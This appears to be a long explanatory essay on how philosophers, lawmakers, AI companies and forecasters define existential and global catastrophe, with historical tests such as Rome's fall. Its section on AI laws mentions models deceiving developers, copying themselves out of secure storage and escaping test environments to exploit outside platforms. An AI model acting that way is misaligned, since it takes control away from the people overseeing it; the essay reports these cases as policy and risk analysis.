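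Comparing the event with extinction prevents value that does not depend on humanity from making the loss look smaller. Suppose distant aliens will enjoy lives worth 1,000 whatever happens on Earth. The three figures become 1,100 for the future as it stands, 1,045 after the event and 1,000 after extinction. The event removes only 5 per cent of all the value in the universe, but 55 per cent of the value that depends on humanity.

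The same comparison fails for anyone who doubts that extinction would be bad. If someone expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, and values it at −10, extinction would be an improvement of 10. The right-hand side becomes −5, so even an event that changes nothing meets the condition. Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark.

### Why not the best possible future?

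Greaves uses an example to argue that "potential" does not mean the best future humanity can still reach. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it.

After the takeover, people might still escape and flourish, so the best possible future is as good as it was before, and by that measure humanity has lost nothing. But the expected value of its future has fallen from 100 to about 1, if we again value life under the dictatorship at zero. Probability has moved from very good futures to very bad ones, and only a measure that includes probabilities reflects this change. Greaves adds that hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back.

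Another reading takes potential to be the value we should expect if humanity behaved as well as it could. Greaves objects that this would leave out futures that should count, such as a permanent dictatorship, which people fear largely because they expect humanity to behave badly. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, just means expected value.

### The secret lock-in

Expected value depends on probabilities, which can change because the world has changed or because people have learned something. Greaves separates the two with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope it will win. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows.

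Suppose the public puts the chance that the regime is permanent at 20 per cent. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and a temporary one 100, the expected value is 80. Then somebody leaks proof that the regime is permanent, and the expected value drops to almost 0. If we calculate E(C) by updating on the news in the ordinary way, the leak counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the leak only reveals that the regime is permanent and doesn't make it so.

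Greaves proposes asking what the leak would cause. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. It takes each possible world without the leak and moves its probability to similar worlds with the leak, where the regime is exactly as permanent as before. In some of these worlds, the proof is convincing but false. The expected value stays at 80, so the leak is terrible news but not a catastrophe.

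Going by the evidence from the public, an event described only as "a dictatorship takes over" is a loss of 20 out of 100, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The takeover counts only if the description includes the regime's permanence.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows, so that discoveries would not count as catastrophes, as they explained in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. On this measure, the chance that the secret regime would last was close to 100 per cent from the day it took over. But it is hard to say where objective probabilities come from. If physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a probability of 1, and no event changes anything's chances. Greaves replies that a fair coin still has a one-half chance of heads in some useful sense, and that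 President Kennedy could sensibly put the chance of nuclear war in 1962 at "between one out of three and even". But one would then have to decide which level of description supplies the probabilities, a complication she finds unhelpful.

She uses probabilities based on the available evidence, but these work poorly for past events. If everyone in 2023 already knows that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010, that knowledge is part of their evidence, so adding the takeover doesn't change the probabilities. One answer is to judge each event by the evidence from just before it happened.

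Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything good in the later future, so the loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction. She would exclude this case because nothing like it is a realistic worry, and the realistic cases all make the future permanently worse. Excluding it is a decision about where to direct attention and doesn't imply that the torture would be less bad.

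In a more recent, mathematical objection, Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may have no expected value. If civilisation spreads into many clusters too far apart to destroy one another, and each can found new ones, the number of clusters could grow enormously, and life in them might be wonderful or miserable. In Wilkinson's model, probability falls so slowly as outcomes become more extreme that the good ones contribute positive infinity to the expected value and the bad ones negative infinity, which leaves the total undefined. Even a small chance that the model is right makes the expected value of the future undefined.

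If so, neither side of Greaves's condition has a value. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can still rank the options people face. Greaves also invites readers to substitute another theory. But her condition depends on the fraction of value an event removes, so any replacement must provide fractions as well as rankings.

### Outcomes short of extinction

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity survives but never develops much further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one group fixed its goals at the start. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny remnant of them.

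Bostrom describes one route to a whimper. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them could work far faster than biological evolution. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning activities that are valuable but unproductive. Others would spend everything on growth and gradually outcompete the minds with hobbies.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. If property rights are secure, the hobbyists lose only in relative terms. Suppose both groups start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year while their rivals' grows by 3 per cent. After 200 years the hobbyists are about seven times richer than they were, but own only 2 per cent of the total. Bostrom says this may or may not be a whimper, depending on how much value the rest of the world has lost. If property rights fail, the hobbyists lose in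 absolute terms and die out. A world government could tax their rivals, but if only some societies did this, the others would outgrow them.

His 2013 paper replaces these groups with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He separates them by whether a civilisation reaches "technological maturity", meaning nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Ord's *The Precipice* has a simpler scheme of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, where a dystopia is a civilisation that survives but contains little or nothing of value. According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

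The table lists the outcomes short of extinction in these two schemes, with Bostrom's 2013 classes first and Ord's dystopias second. Ord's unrecoverable collapse is close to Bostrom's unrecovered collapse. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Outcome | What happens | Does it need a sudden event? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered collapse | Civilisation loses much of its economy and technology and never rebuilds them | Usually, but resources could also run out slowly |
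| Plateauing | Progress stops far below technological maturity | No |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation keeps falling and recovering | Probably, many times |
| Unconsummated realization | A mature civilisation uses its technology badly | No |
| Ephemeral realization | A mature civilisation starts well but is bound to decay | No |
| Subsequent ruination | A mature civilisation with good prospects later loses them | Often, such as an attack by aliens |
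| Enforced dystopia | Some people want the system and impose it on the rest | Often a takeover, but control could tighten gradually |
| Undesired dystopia | Nobody wants the system, but nobody can change it alone | No |
| Desired dystopia | Most people want the system and don't see what is wrong | No |

The EA Forum illustrates an undesired dystopia with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, people live under two rules: they must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. Ord's world of machines that cannot feel is a desired dystopia. Bostrom uses a similar world as an example of unconsummated realization, because it could be very wealthy but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

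Bostrom defines permanent stagnation entirely by technology, so a contented world that stayed at today's technological level forever would qualify. He says explicitly that his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad overall. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination, by contrast, depend on a judgement about how good a future is.

Greaves, Cotton-Barratt and Ord all define an existential catastrophe as an event, which fits the slow outcomes awkwardly. One alternative in Greaves's survey fits them better, because it compares expected value under the objective chances at two times and counts a large enough fall as a catastrophe. If expected value declines by 3 per cent a year and α is 0.5, no single year counts as a catastrophe, but a span of 23 years does, because 0.97^23 is just under 0.5. The result depends on the length of the interval, so anyone who uses this definition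 has to state the interval.

### Existential eucatastrophe

Expected value can also rise suddenly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's clearest example is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future far more valuable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case and friendly advanced AI as a possible future one.

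The idea also helps with the dictatorship that people have a 1 per cent chance of escaping. If they escape, the escape counts as a eucatastrophe, and the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe rather than as something that was harmless all along.

Preventing a catastrophe and bringing about a eucatastrophe can be the same project. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people solve some problem and almost nothing if they fail. When the chance of success is 50 per cent, the expected value is about 50. Success would double it and failure would destroy it, so success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe. When the chance of success is already 99 per cent, success adds only about 1 while failure removes nearly 99, so only the catastrophe remains possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people who try to make the world robust against any danger are pursuing eucatastrophe.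 Greaves finds the connection obscure, since preparing for dangers looks like an ordinary way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### The fall of the western empire, by each definition

The fall of the western Roman empire was not an extinction. It doesn't count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's 2002 grid either, because it affected only one region and was endurable. He classes even worldwide "dark ages" as endurable, provided they pass. Ord likewise says that new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", are not the subject of his book. The fall also doesn't fit any of Bostrom's 2013 classes. The closest is unrecovered collapse, but western Europe recovered, though it took centuries.

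The expected-value definitions give the same answer. We already know that the empire fell, so on Greaves's approach we have to use the evidence available beforehand, around AD 400. Nobody then could have estimated humanity's long-term prospects, so any figure is invented. Suppose the fall reduced the chance that people would one day build a flourishing world civilisation from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. That is a loss of a tenth of the expected value, far below either of Greaves's thresholds. To reach the lower one, the fall would have had to push the chance below 25 per cent, which is hard to believe when Constantinople, Persia, India and China all still had working states.

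Even terrible suffering makes almost no difference to the result. Bruce Frier's estimates give Italy, the Iberian Peninsula, Gaul and Germany, and the Danube region a combined population of about 28 million in AD 164. If all of them had died, the loss would have been about three billionths of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. A delay also matters very little. If Rome's fall had set all of humanity back a thousand years, that would be a millionth of the billion years he assumes. The deaths count in the calculation, but the number of possible future lives is so large that a regional disaster can't pass the test unless it also damages what comes after.

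Whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on whether it is permanent. If the living standards of Gaul in 550 had spread across the world and never improved, that would be an unrecovered collapse, one of the worst outcomes on Bostrom's list. Yet a farmer in 550 could have lived exactly the same life in that world as in the real one, because the two worlds differ only in what happened after the farmer died. Bostrom thinks a permanent collapse needs an explanation of why nobody rebuilds, such as the loss of some critical resource. People in the post-Roman West still had their land and knew how to farm it.

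Whether an event is an existential catastrophe also depends on how one measures value, which the definitions leave open. Torres notes that an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks people were better off before farming, might say that humanity will reach its full potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. To such a person, the end of an empire could look like progress. If Zosimus, a pagan, believed that worship of the old gods gave human life most of its value, then by his measure the Roman state's conversion to Christianity destroyed most of the future's value, and the loss has so far lasted sixteen centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, so under their definition the conversion could be an existential catastrophe by Zosimus's measure.

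## Where do AI laws, company policies and forecasters draw the line?

Lawmakers who regulate AI count harms that an inspector could check, mostly deaths, injuries and dollars of damage, because nobody can measure the expected value of the future. Forecasters also need criteria that can be checked, because somebody must eventually be able to decide whether the predicted event happened.

### American laws

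California's SB 53 has become the model for other states. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, with no time limit (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere and harm from lawful federal government activity.

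The definition mainly determines what companies have to write about, and crossing the threshold is not an offence in itself. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and may not make materially false statements about those risks.

The act sets a lower threshold for what companies must report to the state. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and a single injury is enough if it results from "loss of control of a frontier model". Here, loss of control means one developer losing control of one model. If a model escapes but hurts nobody, the developer usually doesn't have to report it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

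According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft required more than 100 victims but allowed the harm to come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final act halved the victim threshold and kept only "a single incident". Suppose a model defrauds pensioners of $40 million a month for 30 months, or $1.2 billion in all. This is plainly a scheme, but a court would have to decide whether it is also a single incident, because the act doesn't define "incident".

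New York originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that an amendment signed by the governor on 27 March 2026 replaced this with California's definition, almost word for word. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so an AI-triggered stock market crash could wipe out trillions of dollars without meeting the definition.

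Illinois's governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition as virtually identical to those in the California and New York acts. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's threshold is in force.

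U.S. federal law uses the philosophers' terms but defines them differently. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny therefore doesn't qualify, though it would under Bostrom's, Ord's and Greaves's definitions. Global catastrophic risk covers "events or incidents" serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The act sets no numerical threshold or time window. It names emerging technologies as a possible source of danger but doesn't mention loss of control. Such vague definitions are workable because the act requires government officials to assess these risks and take them into account in national disaster planning, so nobody has to decide whether a company has broken it.

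### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI (GPAI), and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) quotes the Act's definition in full. The term covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely. These models must significantly affect the European market, either through their reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a time window, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

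The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the act. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Europe's definition is the broadest of these laws, but the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

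Its reporting rules are much more exact. A company that signs the code must tell the authorities within:

- two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

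Companies must report even a single death. They must also report any patterns they notice, including in near misses, so a regulator could in principle spot a harm that builds up from many small incidents.

The weak point is the phrase about the most advanced models. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they expected the obligations to fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission to make clear that the rules apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. If a million offices replaced their clerks with a cheap, two-year-old model, the resulting risk would probably not count as "systemic".

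### Company frameworks

Companies draw many of their lines around a model's capabilities because they can test for those before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI combines capabilities with a measure of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version listed several conditions for tracking a risk. One was that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a severe harm that happened slowly could qualify if nobody could undo it.

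Under the same version, OpenAI would treat a model's ability to improve AI as critical if the model could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, gave much the same examples of catastrophe as OpenAI (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but added that an AI model must have caused the damage directly. By 2025 its thresholds were mostly capabilities, such as fully automating the work of a junior researcher at the company. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels" rather than a number of deaths. It covered models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down, and models that could be used to change people's beliefs and behaviour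 on a large scale.

Outsiders can't easily check thresholds like these, and the companies that set them can change them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that Meta make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered" and set up audits of its framework. It also urges another developer to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

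The table compares these definitions. None of them limits the time over which the harm must happen.

| Rule | What it measures | Number | Single incident? | Loss of human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Yes | A model evading its developer or user |
| EU AI Act and code | Harm to health, safety, rights or society | None | No | One of four risks that companies must assess |
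| US federal act of 2022 | Extinction, or harm to civilisation | None | "Events or incidents" | No |
| OpenAI (2025 version) | Capabilities, judged by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Partly, in research on models that undermine safeguards |
| Anthropic (2023 and 2025 versions) | Capabilities, with examples of damage | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Mostly indirectly, through automated AI research |
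| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Capabilities | None | No | Yes |

### How large is a global catastrophe?

Researchers who study global catastrophes set far higher thresholds. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reviews them for the United Nations' disaster agency. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. A 2016 report used the deaths of 10 per cent of the world's population, which has since become the usual shorthand. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, within years or decades. Ten per cent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today is 820 million, about 16 million times California's threshold.

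Covid-19 passes the first of these tests on a high estimate of 20 million deaths but fails it on the lower count of 7 million. It falls far short of the second, which even the influenza pandemic of 1918 fails, having killed at most 5.4 per cent of the world's people. Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death as a global catastrophe and cite estimates that it killed more than half of the world's population, but that looks like a figure for Europe. If Europe had 75 million of the world's 400 million people and half of the Europeans died, their deaths amounted to about 9 per cent of humanity. Whether the Black Death passes the second test would then depend on deaths in the Middle East and Asia, where the evidence is thinner.

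Thresholds that combine deaths with money also imply an exchange rate between them, probably by accident. California's is $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, and Bostrom and Ćirković's is $1 million per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is $2 billion per death. Fifty deaths is a much easier threshold to reach than $100 billion in damage, so the experts' median of 62 per cent was probably mostly an estimate of the chance of 50 deaths.

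Sundaram and Mani see a bias towards sudden events in some of this work. A widely used definition of biological catastrophe, for example, requires a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". Researchers at their centre in Cambridge have asked whether a chronic disease that spreads from person to person could do comparable damage. The review also describes a definition by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh that sets no minimum number of deaths. Under it, an event is a global catastrophe if it exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves that system in a significantly worse state. This definition is closer to the tests for collapse based on whether a society still works, and it is just as hard to apply.

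### Forecasts

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months trying to change one another's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The experts' medians were 20 and 6 per cent.

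In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is wider than the tournament's definition, because people could lose power permanently without dying. But the question combines both outcomes, so the answers don't show how much of the probability is for disempowerment.

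The third set of numbers comes from a smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics. Its definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for a million years. This is closer to what philosophers mean, but it still excludes a rich and populous dictatorship, and a forecast of such a collapse couldn't be scored for a million years.

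| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
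| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 30% |
| Worried group, 2023 | The same | 1,000 years | 40% |
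| AI experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |

The researchers' answers in 2023 are not consistent with one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent. The median was twice as high for extinction or disempowerment *because people cannot control AI*, which can't be more likely because it is only one way for the outcome to happen. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years should have lowered the estimates if it changed them at all, but the median stayed at 5 per cent. Small differences between such surveys therefore mean very little.

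The sceptics' estimate rose 250-fold, from 0.12 to 30 per cent, when the question covered 1,000 years instead of 77 and also included a major fall in population and very low well-being. If the sceptics thought that the risk of an existential catastrophe stayed constant, the longer horizon alone would raise their estimate to only about 1.5 per cent. The rest of the increase must come from the wider list of outcomes or from a belief that the danger will grow after 2100, but the study's numbers can't show how much comes from each. The worried group's estimate only doubled, so two groups that had differed by a factor of more than 160 now nearly agreed.

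People also compare forecasts of different events without noticing. Sundaram and Mani report a claim that Toby Ord badly underestimated the danger from volcanoes, because he gave odds of 1 in 10,000 this century while a later paper gave 1 in 6. Ord was estimating the chance that a volcano would cause an existential catastrophe. The later figure is for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, which is a much lower threshold, so both estimates could be right.

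### Testing the thresholds on history

The five-year rule from the 2022 tournament can be tried out on slower losses. If a population falls from N₀ to N₁ over T years at a steady rate, the share it loses every five years is

1 − (N₁ / N₀)^(5/T)

A fall from 30 million to 20 million over 200 years, for example, is a loss of about 1 per cent every five years. The rule applies to the whole world, so the illustrative table below treats each society as if it were the world and uses net population decline as a stand-in for deaths.

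| Case | Total fall | Years | Average loss per five years | Reaches 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary decline from 30 to 20 million | 33% | 200 | 1% | No |
| Central Mexico, if 5 million people lived there in 1519 | 78% | 86 | 8% | No |
| Central Mexico, if 10 million | 89% | 86 | 12% | Yes |
| Central Mexico, if 25 million | 96% | 86 | 17% | Yes |
| Imaginary fall of 90% | 90% | 80 | 13% | Yes |
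| Rapa Nui, from about 3,000 people to 110 | 96% | 15 | 67% | Yes |

The first case would meet the rule only if forecasters extended the five-year window to about 52 years. A steeper decline of 9.9 per cent in every five-year period would also never reach the threshold, even though the population would lose seven-eighths of its people in a century.

For central Mexico, the answer depends on the disputed starting population. But smallpox deaths were concentrated in epidemic years, and an average understates the losses in those years. Even the lowest estimate therefore probably includes some five-year periods with losses well above 10 per cent.

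A population's net decline can also be larger or smaller than its number of deaths. In a population of stable size, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy at birth. With a life expectancy of 28 years, about 3.6 per cent of people died each year, or 18 for every 100 inhabitants over five years, including babies born during that time. An ancient town might therefore meet a rule that counted every death even if nothing unusual happened there. Forecasters avoid this problem by asking only about deaths from a particular cause.

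Conversely, a population can shrink without a single early death. If each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and generations are 30 years apart, only about 7 per cent of the original population remains after 200 years. People can also leave, as some inhabitants of the Maya cities probably did. A rule about deaths excludes both cases, which is right for counting how many people AI killed but not for judging whether a society survived.

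### The case for narrow thresholds

A narrow threshold is easier to enforce. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and New York will fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company can't know whether its statements about catastrophic risk are true unless the term has a fairly definite meaning. Lawyers could argue for years over what counts as "a drastic loss of humanity's potential".

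A narrow law can also produce the evidence for a better one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks and giving officials ways to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

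The single-incident requirement excludes a lot of harm, but for a good reason. Without it, a threshold of 50 deaths would class almost any very popular model as catastrophic, even if it weren't unusually dangerous. A chatbot with a billion users that contributes materially to one death a year for every 10 million of them would contribute to 100 deaths a year. Lawmakers who wanted to include accumulated harm would need a much higher threshold or a rate per user.

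These arguments support narrow thresholds as triggers for legal duties, but not as a definition of the worst that could happen. The state laws are weakest when people lose control of an AI system before anyone gets hurt. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Such an escape falls below the catastrophic threshold in California's SB 53 if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, and the developer often wouldn't have to report it.

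The governor's proposals would widen the reporting rules, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and allow it to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The case for the cap rests partly on "loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development", which can happen without any deaths. These proposals are only recommendations so far. No California law yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

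The proposals still concern AI models that do something dangerous, so, like SB 53, they wouldn't cover a slow and lawful loss of human influence. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity, which would make this gap harder to fix, since much of that loss could happen inside government.

Some of the laws provide for officials to recommend revisions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This requirement does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's new AI office can use its yearly report to recommend changes to any part of New York's act.

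## Whose values decide whether something was lost?

The philosophers' definitions of existential catastrophe leave open whose values should count. Historians face the same question when they ask whether the end of an empire was a loss. There are at least six possible judges, and they often disagree:

- People who lived before the change know what they had, but most of them die before they see what replaces it.
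- People who lived afterwards know what replaced it, but know the earlier world only from stories and ruins.
- Elites wrote most of the records. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, an Egyptian lament often linked to the end of the Old Kingdom, describes civil war and cannibalism. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, told Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, that it "spends a lot more time fretting about poor people becoming richer".
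- Commoners wrote very little, so archaeologists have to study their bones, houses and rubbish.
- Outsiders have less at stake, at least in theory. But Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), recalls the "friends of the Indian" in the nineteenth-century United States, who thought it their moral duty to support turning Indigenous territory into private property.
- An impartial observer is an imaginary judge who knows everything and gives everyone's interests equal weight. Such an observer would still need a theory of what is good for people, and philosophers don't agree on one.

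### Judges formed by the change

People who live after a change can judge it knowing how it turned out, but the change also shaped what they want. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that almost anyone created with a given set of values is glad that the process didn't produce different ones. He imagines that humanity accidentally sets off a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They too would be glad that nobody had stopped it, but their approval wouldn't show that the future had gone well.

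Approval from many generations in a row is no better evidence than approval from one. Suppose values shift a little in each generation, always towards whatever the new conditions reward. Ten generations might each sincerely judge their own world better than their parents', even though the first would be appalled by the tenth. Their judgments might show only that people tend to like what they grew up with.

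Carlsmith therefore asks whether the earlier people would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't forced later generations to share their values. Aristotle defended slavery. If someone could explain to him why it was wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. By this test, abolition was a gain and the beings who want suffering are a disaster.

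It is unclear how much a person's views may change "on reflection". Before he approved of abolition, Aristotle might have to meet the free descendants of slaves, learn some economics and give up much of what he believed about human nature. At some point he would be getting a modern education rather than thinking harder about his own values, and the judge would again be someone shaped by the change being judged. Nobody has an exact rule for where that point lies. Earlier people's values were also shaped by events, often by a still earlier upheaval.

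Even so, the test suits decisions about AI because people alive today are the earlier people, and they are the only judges who can still affect what happens.

### Did collapse free ordinary people?

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* that early states were often bad for their own subjects, who paid taxes in grain, did forced labour and caught one another's diseases. On his account, much of what archaeologists call collapse was people leaving. Wismayer reports that Scott's book overturned some of Kemp's assumptions. Kemp then compiled a list of 300 states from the past 5,000 years for his own book, *Goliath's Curse*, and concluded that collapse was terrible for elites but often a boon for everyone else.

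The claim about elites is too strong, since many great landowners in Roman Gaul kept their estates. The claim about everyone else rests partly on the height of skeletons, because children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. Kemp says that people in the regions Rome later conquered had been getting taller, that this stopped as the empire expanded, and that by the end of the western empire they were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. People in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome's decline.

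The eight-centimetre figure compares the actual population with an imaginary one, so it doesn't mean that people shrank by that much. Suppose average height had been rising by one centimetre a century and then stayed at 166 centimetres for 800 years. Had the trend continued, the average would be 174, so there would be a shortfall of eight centimetres even though average height never fell. Heights probably wouldn't have kept rising for so long under any government.

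Migration could also have raised average height. Kemp says Germanic newcomers would have looked very large to an Italian soldier. If a fifth of the adults in a region were newcomers five centimetres taller than the locals, the average would rise by a centimetre without anyone eating better. Newcomers probably made up a smaller share in most places, so migration explains only part of the change.

Survivor bias is a more serious problem. If an epidemic kills 400 people in a crowded village of 1,000, the other 600 have more land each, and their children might grow three centimetres taller. An archaeologist who measures the later skeletons will find that life improved, which is true for the survivors and their children but not for the 400 who died. Adult height also leaves out everyone who died in childhood. The larger 2019 study of Roman skeletons found that people grew taller as the population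 fell, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Kemp's. Bryan Ward-Perkins's finding that cattle became smaller after Rome is evidence against a general improvement in farming.

Height is only one part of living well. Kemp notes that the average man today is still two centimetres shorter than his Palaeolithic ancestors. By height alone, Ice Age hunters lived better than people today, who have vaccines and low infant mortality, both of which Kemp counts as achievements.

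Kemp's other cases have similar weaknesses. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population, and Kemp says it later reduced inequality and hastened the decline of feudalism. A peasant in 1340 who didn't know whether he would survive would have been choosing between the life he had and an even chance of death or better prospects. Few people would take that bet, even if most survivors' grandchildren were glad of the result.

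Kemp also cites Somalia, where the government fell in 1991. From memory, he told Wismayer that over the following decade mortality fell by 24 per cent, deaths of mothers in childbirth by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. But comparing the start and end of a decade can miss what happened in between, such as the famine of 1992, which killed some 200,000 people or more. The previous government had also spent its last years fighting a civil war, so almost any peace would have looked like an improvement.

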